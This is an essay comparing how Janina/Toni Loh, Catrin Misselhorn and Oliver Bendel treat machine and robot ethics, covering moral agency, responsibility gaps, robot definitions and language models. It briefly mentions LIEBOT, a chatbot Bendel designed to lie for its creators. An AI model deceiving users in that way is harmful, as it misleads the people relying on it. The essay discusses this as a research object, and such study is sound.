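# Janina Loh, Catrin Misselhorn and Oliver Bendel on machine and robot ethics

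## The three authors, their books and what they mean by machine ethics and robot ethics

Machine ethics (in German *Maschinenethik*) is the study of whether and how machines can make moral decisions themselves, and some researchers in the field try to build such machines. Robot ethics (*Roboterethik*) overlaps with it and also covers how people should treat robots and who is responsible for the harm that robots cause. The philosophers Catrin Misselhorn and Toni Loh and the information systems scholar Oliver Bendel have shaped the German-language discussion, which is younger and smaller than the English-language one. In the book *Roboterethik*, Loh reported in 2019 that academic philosophers in the German-speaking countries still did not generally recognise robot ethics as a discipline, and that some of them denied it was ethics at all.

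### The authors

Misselhorn has been professor of philosophy in Göttingen since 2019. Before that she held the chair of philosophy of science and technology in Stuttgart, according to the University of Göttingen's profile, *Prof. Dr. Catrin Misselhorn*. Her main work on the subject is *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Issues in Machine Ethics"), which came out in 2018 and reached a fifth edition in 2022. She has also published books on AI and empathy (2021) and on AI and art (2023).

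Bendel studied philosophy and then earned a doctorate in *Wirtschaftsinformatik*, the German discipline of business information systems, with a thesis on programs that talk to learners. He is a professor at the School of Business of the FHNW, a university of applied sciences in north-western Switzerland, and edited the *Handbuch Maschinenethik* (2019). From September 2026 to August 2027 he is also a visiting scholar at the University of Potsdam. He considers himself a philosopher of technology, according to the announcement of that stay, *Oliver Bendel Joins the University of Potsdam as Visiting Scholar*.

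Loh has been professor of applied ethics at the Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg since October 2024. The books up to and including *Roboterethik* (2019), which Loh wrote while at the University of Vienna, carry the first name Janina, and the publisher's author page, Suhrkamp's *Janina Loh*, still uses it. Recent publications, including the textbook *Feministische Technikphilosophie* (2025), which Thomas (2026) reviewed for a journal on the teaching of philosophy, carry the name Toni Loh. Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Prof. Dr Toni Loh* lists the pronouns "they/them", and the phil.cologne philosophy festival's *About Toni Loh* also lists neopronouns and no pronouns as options.

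### Moral agents and moral patients

All three authors use the terms "moral agent" and "moral patient" from general ethics. A moral agent is a being that can act morally or immorally. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat and then goes away for the weekend instead is a moral agent, and the neighbour can fairly reproach them for breaking the promise. A moral patient is a being that others can treat well or badly in a morally relevant sense. The unfed cat is a moral patient because it has been wronged, but nobody would accuse it of acting immorally if it clawed the sofa. German texts often use the terms "subject" and "object" of moral action instead.

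In a 2017 article, also called *Roboterethik*, Loh pointed out that every moral agent also has moral value and is therefore a moral patient, but not every moral patient is an agent. Loh defines moral objects very broadly, including animals and plants but also houses, cars, smartphones and whole ecosystems. Something can be a moral object because it has value for its own sake (intrinsic value) or merely because it is useful to somebody (instrumental value). Loh can therefore call a robot an object of moral action without holding that a person who kicks it wrongs the robot.

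### Where the field belongs

Loh, Misselhorn and Bendel disagree about what kind of field this is. Their disagreement is clearest in how they respond to the old objection that ethics concerns human action, machines do not act, and an ethics of machines therefore has no subject matter.

In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, Misselhorn (2018) defines machine ethics as developing an ethics for machines, as opposed to an ethics for humans who deal with machines. The ethics of nuclear power is of the latter sort, since it concerns how people should handle a technology. Machine ethics concerns whether people can and should build machines that make moral decisions and carry them out. Her example is whether a robot vacuum cleaner that comes upon a ladybird should suck it up, scare it off or drive around it. No human steers the device, so it is autonomous in a minimal sense, and the choice is a moral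 one because it concerns whether one may kill animals to keep a floor clean. Ordinary models cannot make that choice, she notes, but a prototype with an added ethics module could.

Misselhorn uses board games to answer the objection that the programmer makes the decision and the vacuum cleaner merely executes it. A chess program plays far better than its developers, so they clearly do not dictate its moves. She also cites the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the newest examples when she wrote. Her reply succeeds against the idea that developers settle each decision in advance. It is weaker against the idea that they settle the purpose of those decisions, because the chess program's developers chose winning as its goal.

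Bendel answers more like an engineer. In *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?* (2019), his own chapter in the handbook, he defines the subject of the field as the morality in the machine and compares its critics with those who spent decades telling AI researchers that no system could be intelligent. He thinks such critics overlook that one can use these terms metaphorically or to describe a future aim. That aim need not copy human morality. It may be a morality without human weaknesses or an altogether different one, although he concedes that one would then have to ask whether "morality" is still the right word. For him, a machine ethics that never attempts to build anything concrete does not deserve the name. His LADYBIRD, a design for an animal-friendly robot vacuum cleaner, has a fixed rule against killing ladybirds and lets its owner decide whether to spare spiders. Bendel uses construction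 of this kind as a method of inquiry. He puts a moral rule into a device, examines what the device does, and takes the contradictions and surprises back to the ethical question.

He also expects ethicists to learn something from the exercise. In *Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), an article for the magazine *ict*, he matched ethical theories with types of software: an ethics of duty with systems of ranked rules, an ethics of consequences with formulas that weigh up harm, and virtue ethics with systems that learn. He thought existentialist and materialist theories were a poor fit. Why a machine can process some theories and not others is then a question about the theories. This helps to explain why Bendel treats machine ethics as a counterpart to human ethics. In 2013 he still left open whether machine ethics belonged within information and technology ethics or on the same level as human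 ethics. By 2017 he had settled on the latter, and the summary of his 2018 article in APuZ, a German periodical for civic education, again set machine ethics apart from the "classic" applied ethics.

Loh objects to this by name in the introduction to *Roboterethik*, arguing that ethics since Aristotle has dealt with human action, because only humans act from intentions, norms and reasons. Machine ethics must therefore be an applied ethics, a *Bereichsethik*, and robot ethics a sub-branch of it, since all robots are machines but not all machines are robots. Loh divides the applied ethics into those for special areas of human life, such as medicine, war or business, and those for dealings with a nonhuman counterpart. Robot ethics belongs in the second group, with animal ethics as its closest relative. Loh answers the complaint about the missing subject matter by considering robots as moral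 patients, arguing that even if no robot can ever act morally, people still have to decide what sort of value robots have, and that this question belongs in ethics.

Loh also hints that Bendel is inconsistent, because he grants that ethics "usually" concerns the morals of humans and then puts machine ethics on a par with human ethics. This is not very convincing, since "usually" allows exceptions. Loh and Bendel are also closer than this disagreement suggests, since both call robot ethics a special field of machine ethics. Bendel also calls it the "germ cell" of machine ethics, because the study of robots came first.

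The gap between Loh and Misselhorn is wider, though Loh does not remark on it here. Loh classes all of machine ethics as ethics for dealing with a nonhuman counterpart, while Misselhorn's definition excludes it from very nearly that class. The argument that robots are a kind of machine relies on classifying fields by what people study in them, whereas Misselhorn classifies fields by the question people try to answer. By her classification, robot ethics in Loh's sense cannot fall wholly within machine ethics, because much of it concerns how people should treat robots. Another text titled *Roboterethik*, hosted online by the organisation Ordo socialis, even reverses the order, treating machine ethics as the subdiscipline of robot ethics that deals with robots' growing intelligence and autonomy as distinct from their looks and manner. *Soziale Roboter, Empathie und Emotionen*, a research report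 on social robots, cites both Bendel and Loh for the observation that people define robot ethics in quite different ways.

Much of this is a dispute about labels, but Loh's premise that only humans act is substantive, because the classification rests on it. The premise also fits poorly with the rest of the book. Loh goes on to treat it as an open question whether robots can be moral agents, and then presents "inclusive" approaches, which place agency in relations between humans and nonhumans and so cast doubt on the premise. If those approaches are right, Loh's reason for denying machine ethics equal rank with human ethics is much weaker.

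### The plans of the two books

The tables of contents show the same difference in interests.

| Misselhorn, *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* | Loh, *Roboterethik* |
|---|---|
| Foundations: artificial intelligence; thought, consciousness and emotion; ethics (pp. 17–69) | Areas of robotics and their ethical questions (pp. 19–34) |
| Machines as moral agents; implementing morality; human and machine (pp. 70–135) | Robots as moral agents; as moral patients; inclusive approaches; interim assessment (pp. 35–125) |
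| Care systems; military robots and drones; autonomous driving (pp. 136–204) | Robots as subjects of responsibility; as objects of responsibility; inclusive approaches; interim assessment (pp. 126–203) |
| Outlook: the singularity (pp. 205–222) | Plea for an inclusive and critical discourse (pp. 204–212) |

Misselhorn's book moves from theory to construction to use. Her 28-page chapter on implementation covers three ways of giving a machine moral capacities: working from general rules down to cases, working from single cases up to rough generalisations, and combining the two. Loh's table of contents lists nothing equivalent. Misselhorn puts applications last because she holds that whether machines with morals are a good thing can only be settled for a given use. She judges their use in care most favourably and raises fundamental moral objections to autonomous weapons and cars.

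*Roboterethik* begins with sixteen pages on applications. The applications range more widely than Misselhorn's, from industrial work and driving to medicine and care, sex robots and the military, but Loh uses them as examples for what follows. The main part of the book goes through a single scheme twice. Loh first discusses robots as agents, then as patients, then in the light of inclusive approaches, which question the division between agents and patients. Loh then takes the same three steps for responsibility. The 2017 article still divided robot ethics into two fields, agents and patients, and Loh added the inclusive approaches as a third only in the book. They get 26 pages in the first round, slightly more than either of the other two parts, and 11 in the second, less than half as many as either of the others.

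The second half of Loh's book is about responsibility because Loh regards it as a basic category of ethics that also leads into law, politics and economics. Misselhorn discusses responsibility in her chapter on human and machine and returns to it for each application.

### What counts as a robot

Loh defines a robot as an electromechanical machine that (a) has its own body, (b) has at least one processor, (c) has sensors that gather information about the world, (d) has effectors or actuators that turn signals into mechanical movement, (e) behaves autonomously or at least appears to, and (f) can act physically on its surroundings. Each condition is necessary, and the six together are sufficient.

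Loh presents this as an extended version of a definition by Misselhorn from 2013. Misselhorn's version, as Loh reports it in the 2017 article, already includes the processor, the sensors, the actuator, the real or apparent autonomy and the influence on the surroundings. Loh's main addition is embodiment, since Misselhorn's version does not list having a body of its own as a separate condition and does not require the influence to be physical.

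Paro, a furry mechanical seal that carers use with dementia patients, counts as a robot because it responds to stimuli and moves its head, tail and eyes. The da Vinci system, with which surgeons operate through four mechanical arms, does not count as one, because a surgeon controls it throughout and it has no autonomy even in a weak sense. Remote-controlled drones are excluded for the same reason. An ordinary computer is excluded because it does not physically act on its surroundings.

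Loh also explicitly excludes chatbots, which have no body and move nothing. Taken literally, Loh's definition of a machine excludes them too, because it requires parts that a drive system sets in motion, and a program has none. Chatbots, which Bendel has often built and through which most people now meet AI, therefore fall outside robot ethics in the narrow sense and have an uncertain place even in the wider field of machine ethics. Bendel's list of machines is broader. In 2013 it already included software agents and the computers used in automated trading, and he gave chatbots their own section as possible subjects of morality.

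Bendel had good reason to, because one of his students had put questions about suicide to the chatbots on company websites. Most of the answers were angry, uncomprehending or cryptic. Only one chatbot referred the student to a helpline, which was of no use in the country where the student's invented user lived. Bendel judged that such answers could have been deadly for a person in real distress. Some of the article is out of date, such as the remark that no program could understand, write or translate texts satisfactorily, which no longer holds for today's language models. The moral problem remains, and it arises even with machines that have no physical body.

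Loh acknowledges the difficulty in the introduction, conceding that embodiment, autonomy and influence are ambiguous terms. Loh describes a large grey area that philosophers of technology ought to explore, and allows for robots "in a wider sense" that fail one or more of the conditions. A year earlier, in a workshop handout, Loh (2018) had still used "robot" and "artificial system" as synonyms, so chatbots would have counted as robots. Loh adopted the stricter usage because a loose one would end up making "robot" mean the same as "machine". Loh and Misselhorn have both since moved closer to the systems that the definition excludes. Misselhorn published a text on large language models in machine ethics in 2023, and one of Loh's courses for the winter of 2026/27 combines robot ethics with AI and digitalisation.

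## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

Misselhorn, Bendel and Loh agree that a machine can be a moral agent in some reduced sense, but that the machines they wrote about were not moral agents in the way adult humans are. They disagree about how much a machine must be able to do to be called "moral".

### Misselhorn's argument

The most explicit argument is in Misselhorn's *Maschinenethik und „Artificial Morality“* (2018), an article for APuZ. Its steps are:

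1. A being is an agent to the degree that it is the source of its own behaviour and acts for reasons.
2. A system is the source of its own behaviour, in a simple sense, if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to changing conditions and can start an activity without direct human intervention.
3. Some machines controlled by computers meet these three conditions.
4. A system acts for reasons, in a functional sense, if it has internal states that do the work that beliefs, desires and intentions do in humans.
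5. Some software has such states.
6. So some machines are agents in a functional sense.
7. An agent is a moral agent, in a simple form, if its reasons are moral ones.
8. Software can represent moral values in such a way that they work as reasons.
9. So a machine can be a moral agent in a functional sense.

Step 2 requires little. Misselhorn does not think an agent's actions must begin with the agent and have no earlier cause, an idea from one philosophical tradition that she regards as contested. She takes her three conditions from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. A heating system that learns when its owners come home arguably meets all three, so the argument depends mostly on step 4.

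Step 4 adapts an account of reasons that goes back to David Hume. For example, someone's reason for going to the library is their desire for a particular book together with their belief that the library has it. Some philosophers add an intention, which turns the desire into a plan. For step 5, Misselhorn points to software that follows the "belief–desire–intention" model and has separate symbols for each of the three. Her example for step 8 is a care system that has patient autonomy as one of its values. The system tries to change any situation that it concludes violates this value.

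Whether step 4 is true depends on what counts as doing the same work. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) places her own view between two others. On the view usually ascribed to Daniel Dennett, a chess computer wants to win if assuming so helps people predict its moves, whatever goes on inside it. She thinks this view makes moral agency too easy for machines. Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of computations over symbols with a structure like that of sentences, which she thinks makes moral agency extremely difficult for machines. She also considers John Searle's argument that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. She replies that even if Searle is right, machines can have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which involve no conscious experience and get their meaning from programmers and users. She considers these sufficient for functional moral agency.

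This leaves the threshold for moral agency open. A person who believes that lying is wrong usually avoids lying, feels guilty after a lie, resents the lies of others and can argue about exceptions. Misselhorn grants that machines have at most some of these connections between belief, behaviour, feeling and reasoning. A critic can therefore accept her method and still think that choosing behaviour to fit a stored value is too small a part of morality to count as morality.

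### Moral action without responsibility

In 2018 Misselhorn gave four reasons why such a machine is not a full moral agent. Its morality normally covers a single area of use, whereas human morality can extend to any part of life. It has no consciousness, so it cannot feel compassion or guilt. It has no free will, so it cannot recognise the moral option and still decide against it. She adds that machines should not have this ability anyway, to protect their users. Finally, it cannot reflect on its values, justify them or change them independently. She concludes from this last point that machines cannot bear moral responsibility, which makes them a special case of moral action without responsibility.

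She argues differently in *Roboterethik* (2019), a paper for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. (This is the text on the Ordo socialis website in which she classes machine ethics as a branch of robot ethics.) There she holds that an agent is responsible for an action only if it acted of its own free will, the action would not have happened without it, it intended or at least accepted the consequences, and it knew them or could reasonably have found them out. She writes that machines have no free will and that ascribing intention and knowledge to them is also problematic.

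Misselhorn accepts functional equivalents of belief and intention as good enough for action but not for responsibility, which may seem inconsistent. Her best answer is that responsibility takes free will, which she also requires in 2022. One could add that holding someone responsible involves blame, and that there is little point in blaming something that cannot feel guilt.

If a machine acts but bears no responsibility, there may be cases in which nobody is responsible. Misselhorn takes this argument from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, who made it about war robots. Suppose a robot kills people in breach of the laws of war, although nobody programmed it to do so, nobody could have foreseen it and nobody could intervene once the operation had begun. Then no human is responsible either. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Misselhorn thinks the argument extends to autonomous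 cars.

### Bendel's strange subjects

Bendel's article in the same issue, *Überlegungen zur Disziplin der Maschinenethik*, calls some machines new and strange "subjects of morality" but gives no comparable list of conditions. These machines can survey their options very quickly and then apply a moral rule, or estimate the moral consequences and choose. He thinks animals cannot do this, although he grants chimpanzees and elephants "pre-moral" qualities. In this one respect, an advanced robot stands between animals and humans.

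Bendel follows the philosopher Annemarie Pieper, for whom good and evil presuppose a good or evil will. Machines have no will, so in his view they are neither good nor evil. He compares most moral machines to human fundamentalists because they rigidly follow the rules people have instilled in them. He hesitates to say that they have duties. At most they have obligations, meaning tasks people delegate to them, and he is unsure even of that.

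Bendel distinguishes three levels of responsibility. A machine might have primary responsibility because someone has entrusted something to it, though he thinks this needs closer study. Secondary responsibility means that others can call the machine to account, and he doubts that this makes sense, because the machine would not care. Tertiary responsibility is legal. He says lawyers can construct anything, even an "electronic person" that one could sue, but as an ethicist he is cautious about this. The first level is hardly responsibility in Misselhorn's sense, since people also entrust valuables to a safe, so his position is close to hers in substance.

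Bendel regards his machines as subjects of morality but not objects of it, because he thinks that nobody wrongs a robot by hitting or destroying it. Loh holds that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but counts even merely useful things as moral patients, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

### Loh's degrees of agency

In the 2017 article, Loh builds on *Moral Machines* (2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who measure moral agency on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A machine has operational morality if its designers and users control it completely, so that its behaviour merely extends the designers' values. It has functional morality if it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them. For this it need only work as if it understood or felt something. So far, only humans have full moral agency.

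Loh's two examples, Kismet and Cog, are research robots from the 1990s. Kismet moves its head, ears, eyes and lips and reacts to human voices. Loh follows Wallach and Allen in treating it as an operational agent, but notes that it is hard to call Kismet autonomous when its users control it completely. Cog found out by trial and error that a toy car does not roll when pushed from the side. From then on it pushed the car only from the front or back, although nobody had programmed it to. Loh calls Cog a very weak functional agent, or perhaps a strong operational one. Loh also credits Cog with much more ethical sensitivity than Kismet, but the toy car example is better evidence of autonomy than of morality, because Cog learned only how the car rolls.

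Loh and Misselhorn read Wallach and Allen's scale differently. Loh lists an autopilot among their operational agents, whereas Misselhorn reports in 2022 that they class it as functional because it has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity to values. She infers that a machine can have functional morality without being an agent, so she sets her own conditions.

Loh tries to draw the boundary more sharply with a distinction from computer science. A deterministic algorithm always takes the same steps from a given input to the same output. A "determined" algorithm always reaches the same output but can take different steps to get there, and a non-determined one can also reach different outputs. Loh places deterministic machines close to simple tools, determined ones at the operational level and non-determined ones at the functional level. This does not work well, because a program can be non-determined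 without having learned anything, for example if it tosses a virtual coin. A learning program can also be fully deterministic, in which case it learns the same thing every time from the same data.

The upper limit is clearer. Loh takes four kinds of autonomy from the philosopher Stephen Darwall:

- Personal autonomy is the ability to set one's own values and ultimate ends.
- Moral autonomy is the ability to reflect on one's principles and ethical convictions.
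- Rational autonomy is the ability to act on the weightiest reasons.
- Agential autonomy is behaviour that external factors do not completely determine.

Loh thinks machines can simulate the last two. Algorithms can represent the weighing of reasons, and a machine can change its internal states without an external stimulus. Loh expected the first two to remain human for a long time, and found it hard to imagine a machine with an equivalent of the human ability to form desires about one's own desires.

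### The vacuum cleaner and the ladybird

Bendel's LADYBIRD, a robot that stops work as soon as it recognises a ladybird, is a good test because it is simple. It began as a design in 2014 and became a prototype in 2017, according to *The Morality Menu as a Model for Siri?* (2026), a post on his blog.

Bendel considers the robot vacuum cleaner a subject of morality because it recognises a situation and applies a moral rule. It is not a good machine in Pieper's sense, because it has no wish to spare ladybirds. At most it has primary responsibility, in that someone has given it the task of sparing them. There is no point in holding it to account if it sucks one up.

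Misselhorn uses a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds as an example of an artificial moral agent, but it may not meet her own conditions. If the device simply connects a red pattern with black spots to a stop command, it has nothing corresponding to a belief and a separate desire. It is then more like the alarm that warns pilots when they fly too low. She discusses James Moor's classification, in which the construction of such an alarm reflects moral values, but she denies that the alarm is really an agent. To meet her conditions, the vacuum cleaner would need a stored value, such as sparing small animals, and a belief that there is a small animal ahead. It would then drive on if it found that the ladybird was a plastic toy, and it could choose between stopping and steering around a real one.

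In the Teachtoday interview *The moral of the machine*, Bendel describes "annotated decision trees", which take a machine through a series of questions, such as how big something is or how far away it is. Notes beside the questions record why each one matters. The notes make the moral reasons explicit for human readers, but the machine needs only the answers to choose what to do.

By Loh's criteria, the simple device is an operational agent at most, because its rule extends its designers' values. It would move towards the functional level if it learned from experience which animals to avoid and how. All three would agree on how the device works, but Bendel and Misselhorn disagree about whether it is enough for a machine to apply a moral rule, or whether the rule must also work as a reason inside the machine.

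### Whether the programmer decides

The objection that the programmer makes the decision is strongest for a device whose only moral rule was written by its developers. Misselhorn replies that developers cannot foresee every move of a chess program, but that does not answer the objection in this case. In 2022 she added the example of MuZero, which learns board games without being told the rules. She concluded that the lack of human prediction and control makes it sensible to speak of an "artificial agent". Unpredictability may show that the developers did not make a particular decision, but dice are unpredictable too, so it does not show that the machine made it.

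Loh's discussion of Misselhorn contains a better reply. On this view, a being is autonomous if factors inside it determine its actions and it has some control over those factors, while how they got there is secondary. Loh suggests, with some exaggeration, that upbringing is a very soft form of programming and programming a hard form of upbringing. If getting values from someone else ruled out agency, few humans would be agents. The comparison is limited, though, because people can come to reject what their parents taught them, which takes the moral autonomy that Loh reserved for humans.

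Bendel writes that an autonomous car cannot avoid deciding, because driving straight on in an emergency is also a decision, but that the developer supplied that decision. He keeps the word "decision" because it is difficult to talk about machines without such words. He says that anyone who denies that machines decide would also have to deny that robots play football.

### Whether machine ethics makes sense at all

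Karsten Weber, who works on technology assessment and applied ethics in Regensburg, raises a more radical objection. In his chapter in Rath, Krotz and Karmasin's collection *Maschinenethik* (2019), he calls machine ethics senseless in both concept and content. The chapter's main title, "Autonomy and morality as ascription", indicates his reason. If autonomy and morality exist only where people ascribe them, it seems a mistake to investigate which machines possess them.

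That conclusion follows only if such ascriptions cannot be right or wrong. Dennett also treats beliefs as something people ascribe, but in his view an ascription fails if it does not help predict behaviour. Misselhorn goes further and names internal states that a machine either has or lacks. Her claim that a given program has such states can be false, so it is not senseless. Weber's charge is stronger as an objection to the vocabulary. One can fully describe what the vacuum cleaner does without the word "moral", and Misselhorn needs to explain what the word adds.

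Others object to the word "autonomy". According to another paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, it used to mean that free beings bind themselves by laws, and has come to mean that a technical system steers itself. Misselhorn's basic autonomy is of the technical kind, as she makes clear, but a reader who meets "autonomous moral agent" without her definitions could easily take it in the older sense. Julchen Brieger, writing in the same collection as Weber, argues that no machine could act as Kant's ethics requires. Misselhorn agrees that machines have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with duty, but her functional agents do not need them.

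When the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023), Germany's national ethics council, presented its report on humans and machines, its short answer was that neither present nor future machines can act intentionally in the full sense. Julian Nida-Rümelin introduced the philosophical grounds with Wittgenstein's remark that no phenomenon seen from outside could ever be the intention itself. If that is right, no technical advance will change the answer. But the remark also applies to what we can observe of other people, so it does not by itself separate humans from machines.

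### What language models change

Arguments of this kind are as good or bad now as they were in 2018, and so is Bendel's view, in the Teachtoday interview, that robots will never have feelings because feelings need a biochemical basis. Other premises were about the technology of the time. Loh wrote in 2017 that driving systems could not learn, but today's systems rely heavily on machine learning. Bendel's "fundamentalists" were programs with fixed rules, but his later chatbots use language models, as the blog post *A Look Back at GOODBOT* notes.

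Two of Misselhorn's four reasons are also out of date. Language models can discuss moral questions from any area of life, give reasons for their answers, and revise them when a user objects. In 2018 she argued that machines are not responsible because they cannot reflect on and justify their values, so that conclusion now depends on her later versions of the argument, which rely on free will and intentionality.

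A separate question is whether a language model acts on the moral reasons it gives. Unlike belief–desire–intention software, a language model has no labelled places for beliefs and desires, so researchers would have to establish whether anything in its network plays those roles. The model's own explanation is not sufficient evidence, because it can produce a good justification for an answer it reached in some other way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen cases. A good result on such tests does not meet Misselhorn's standard, though it may meet Dennett's.

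A small study from one of Bendel's courses in 2024 illustrates the problem. Şahan Hatemo asked Llama-2-13B-chat, now an old model, whether to divert a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one person instead of five. The model answered as eight personas, most defined by nationality, and Hatemo collected 30 answers per persona in each round over three days. According to Bendel's blog, the Western personas were more willing to divert the streetcar than the Eastern ones, and the Japanese persona repeatedly appealed to *giri*, a sense of duty. The model gave reasons, but they varied with the role it was playing. Newer models may well be more consistent.

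Bendel regards the guardrails and fine-tuning of language models as machine ethics in everyday use. He initiated the 2024 thesis project in which Myriam Rellstab developed Miss Tammy, a chatbot for schools that follows rules of online etiquette. He is reluctant to attribute intentions to the models. In a view quoted on his blog, he says that a model that makes things up is not strictly a lying machine, because it has no intention to deceive, or none that anyone could easily prove. Even LIEBOT, the chatbot he designed to lie, does so "in a way" on behalf of its creators. In 2026 a list of his terms on the blog included the "proxy machine with proxy morality", which carries out moral rules defined by humans and has neither consciousness nor responsibility.

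This is clearer than "strange subject", because it says whose morality the machine follows. It fits LADYBIRD better than it fits a language model. Developers wrote LADYBIRD's rule, but they shape a language model partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and nobody fully defines in advance what the model will learn. A machine that developed a morality of its own would no longer be a proxy. In 2018 Bendel hoped to build self-learning machines of this kind, and warned that they could be extremely dangerous.

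Language models also make Loh's upper limit harder to defend. In 2017 Loh credited machines with rational and agential autonomy because they could behave as if they had both. By that standard, a language model that criticises a moral principle and proposes a better one has moral autonomy too. Personal autonomy is a harder case, since developers and users still set most of the model's goals. Loh could answer that simulating moral autonomy is not enough, but would then have to explain why simulation is enough for rational and agential autonomy.

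## Human-centred ethics and Loh's inclusive alternative

The word "anthropocentrism" covers at least three claims, and a philosopher can reject one of them while accepting another:

- Only humans have intrinsic value, and everything else matters only because of its value to humans.
- Human capacities are the measure of moral agency, so that asking whether a machine can act morally means asking how far it resembles a human.
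- Only humans decide which beings have moral standing.

In a 2017 article, Loh uses "anthropocentrism" for the claim that only humans have intrinsic value. The usual alternatives extend intrinsic value to everything that can suffer (pathocentrism), everything alive (biocentrism) or the whole of nature (physiocentrism).

Neither Bendel nor Misselhorn restricts moral concern to humans. Bendel designed LADYBIRD to protect insects, and he denies that robots can have feelings, which suggests that his criterion for being a moral patient is sentience, perhaps together with a will to live. In her APuZ article, Misselhorn wants autonomous cars to put human lives before those of animals but to spare animals where possible. She also asks whether people would have duties to machines that had consciousness, free will or the capacity for moral reflection, a question that makes sense only if a being can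 have moral standing without being human.

Misselhorn uses humans as the measure of agency, both for her functional agents and for full moral agency. But in the introduction to *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, she says that one can work on an ethics for machines without regarding humans as moral machines. Bendel relies less on the human model, since he allows for a machine morality quite unlike ours. Loh still measured machines against humans in 2017, crediting them with two of the four kinds of autonomy that humans have.

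The claim about who decides is the hardest to avoid, because so far only humans have decided. In 2016 Loh, then writing as Janina Sombetzki, discussed the charge of "epistemic anthropocentrism", a term from the philosopher Angelika Krebs. Loh saw some value in robot ethics applying familiar human questions to new objects, because this showed that the questions were still useful. By 2019 Loh thought the questions were part of the problem.

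### A person who beats a robot

Suppose a man beats his household robot with a stick. He owns it, nobody is watching, and it feels nothing.

For Bendel, who does not count robots as moral patients, there is no victim here, only damage to the man's own property.

Misselhorn has no reason to disagree about the robot, but she also considers what the beating shows about the man. In her introduction, she says she will discuss *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about humanlike robots, and conclude that people show true humanity also, and especially, in how they treat machines. On this view, the beating can be a moral failing even though it has no victim. Kant argued similarly that cruelty to animals dulls the compassion people need for one another. With robots, the link would presumably be empathy, the subject of Misselhorn's 2021 book. A whimpering robot arouses empathy, which a man has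 to suppress to keep hitting it.

The strength of this argument depends partly on psychology. If beating robots made nobody crueller to people or animals, the Kantian reason against it would no longer apply, leaving only a judgement about the man's character. The argument also applies much better to some robots than to others, since kicking a robot vacuum cleaner requires no more suppression of empathy than kicking an ordinary object.

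In the 2019 book, Loh makes a related argument about harm to other people, using the example of Samantha, a sex robot whose makers gave it a "moral code" and the ability to say no. Extending the reasoning of Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, Loh argues that such a "no" is not a real refusal and may invite users to override it, which would make rape look like ordinary sex. Because the victims in this argument are human, Bendel could accept it without changing his mind about what robots are.

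Misselhorn considers consciousness, free will and moral reflection neither necessary nor desirable in machines built for practical use, partly because duties to such machines would complicate their use. If engineers leave these capacities out, nobody will own a robot that can be wronged. But this approach works only if people can tell whether a machine is conscious, and Loh doubts that they can.

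### Learning as a source of value

In 2017 Loh proposed a position on which the man might wrong the robot itself, and called it "mathenocentrism", from a Greek word for learning. Loh placed it alongside the other "-centrisms". On this view, whatever can learn has intrinsic value. Loh ties learning to the "non-determined" algorithms that also mark functional morality, so robots that run mainly on "determined" algorithms would have only instrumental value, though possibly a lot of it.

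Loh proposed this tentatively, with a "perhaps", and repeated it a year later. It clearly implies that the man wrongs the beaten robot if the robot can learn. But Loh does not explain why learning should matter so much. Suffering matters to the one who suffers, but learning does not evidently matter to a spam filter that improves with each message. Taken literally, the proposal gives intrinsic value to much of today's ordinary software but not to a person who has permanently lost the ability to learn, unless some other principle protects them.

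Mathenocentrism also has the same structure as the positions it was meant to supplement, since it includes beings with a particular capacity and excludes the rest. Within two years, Loh was criticising that structure.

### Exclusive and inclusive approaches

The third field, which Loh added to robot ethics in 2019, covers alternatives to theories of this kind. Loh calls the traditional theories "exclusive" and the alternatives "inclusive", meaning that they take nonhuman beings seriously as moral counterparts. This differs from the use of *Inklusion* in German debates about schools and jobs, where it usually refers to people with disabilities.

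An exclusive theory sets out required capacities, such as consciousness, free will or autonomy, and admits only beings that have them. By this definition, Misselhorn and Bendel both hold exclusive positions, although they require different capacities. Loh also held one in 2017.

Loh raised three objections to this procedure in a 2020 podcast interview, which Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) published as a transcript, *Dass Roboter uns Emotionen vorgaukeln, kann sehr wichtig sein* ("That robots feign emotions for us can be very important"). The first is that the list comes from humans. Asked whether robots can act morally, Loh answered *jein*, a German blend of yes and no, because a plain yes would already accept the human standard. The second is that nobody can verify the capacities from outside. A surgeon who opened a skull would not find free will there, and people credit one another with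 it largely because they look and behave alike. The third is that people have denied such capacities to other people because of skin colour, ethnicity or disability, and then denied that those people were fully human. Including some animals or plants does not remove this danger, since somebody is always left out.

The historical objection is weaker than it looks because those who denied that enslaved people could reason were wrong about the facts, and applying their own criterion correctly would have refuted them. Their error shows that people apply such criteria in bad faith, which is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the criteria are unfair to simple machines such as toasters.

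Loh's inclusive alternative treats consciousness, autonomy and responsibility as capacities that arise when humans and nonhumans do something together, rather than as attributes that a being has or lacks. One can ascribe them only to the whole arrangement, so no individual can possess them or be denied them. This blurs the line between the subjects and the objects of moral action, and Loh speaks of "subject-objects".

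The background to this is critical posthumanism, to which Loh subscribes. In a review of Loh's earlier introduction to the subject, Schwerzmann (2020) distinguishes it from two movements with which it is easily confused. Transhumanists want to improve human beings by technical means, and technological posthumanists expect a superintelligence to replace them. Critical posthumanists instead question the picture of "the human" inherited from the Enlightenment, along with the oppositions that support it: man and woman, nature and culture, subject and object. Loh does not want to abolish these categories completely, and makes a comparison with gender. People may go on calling themselves women or men, or humans, if it matters to them, but nothing moral or legal should depend on it.

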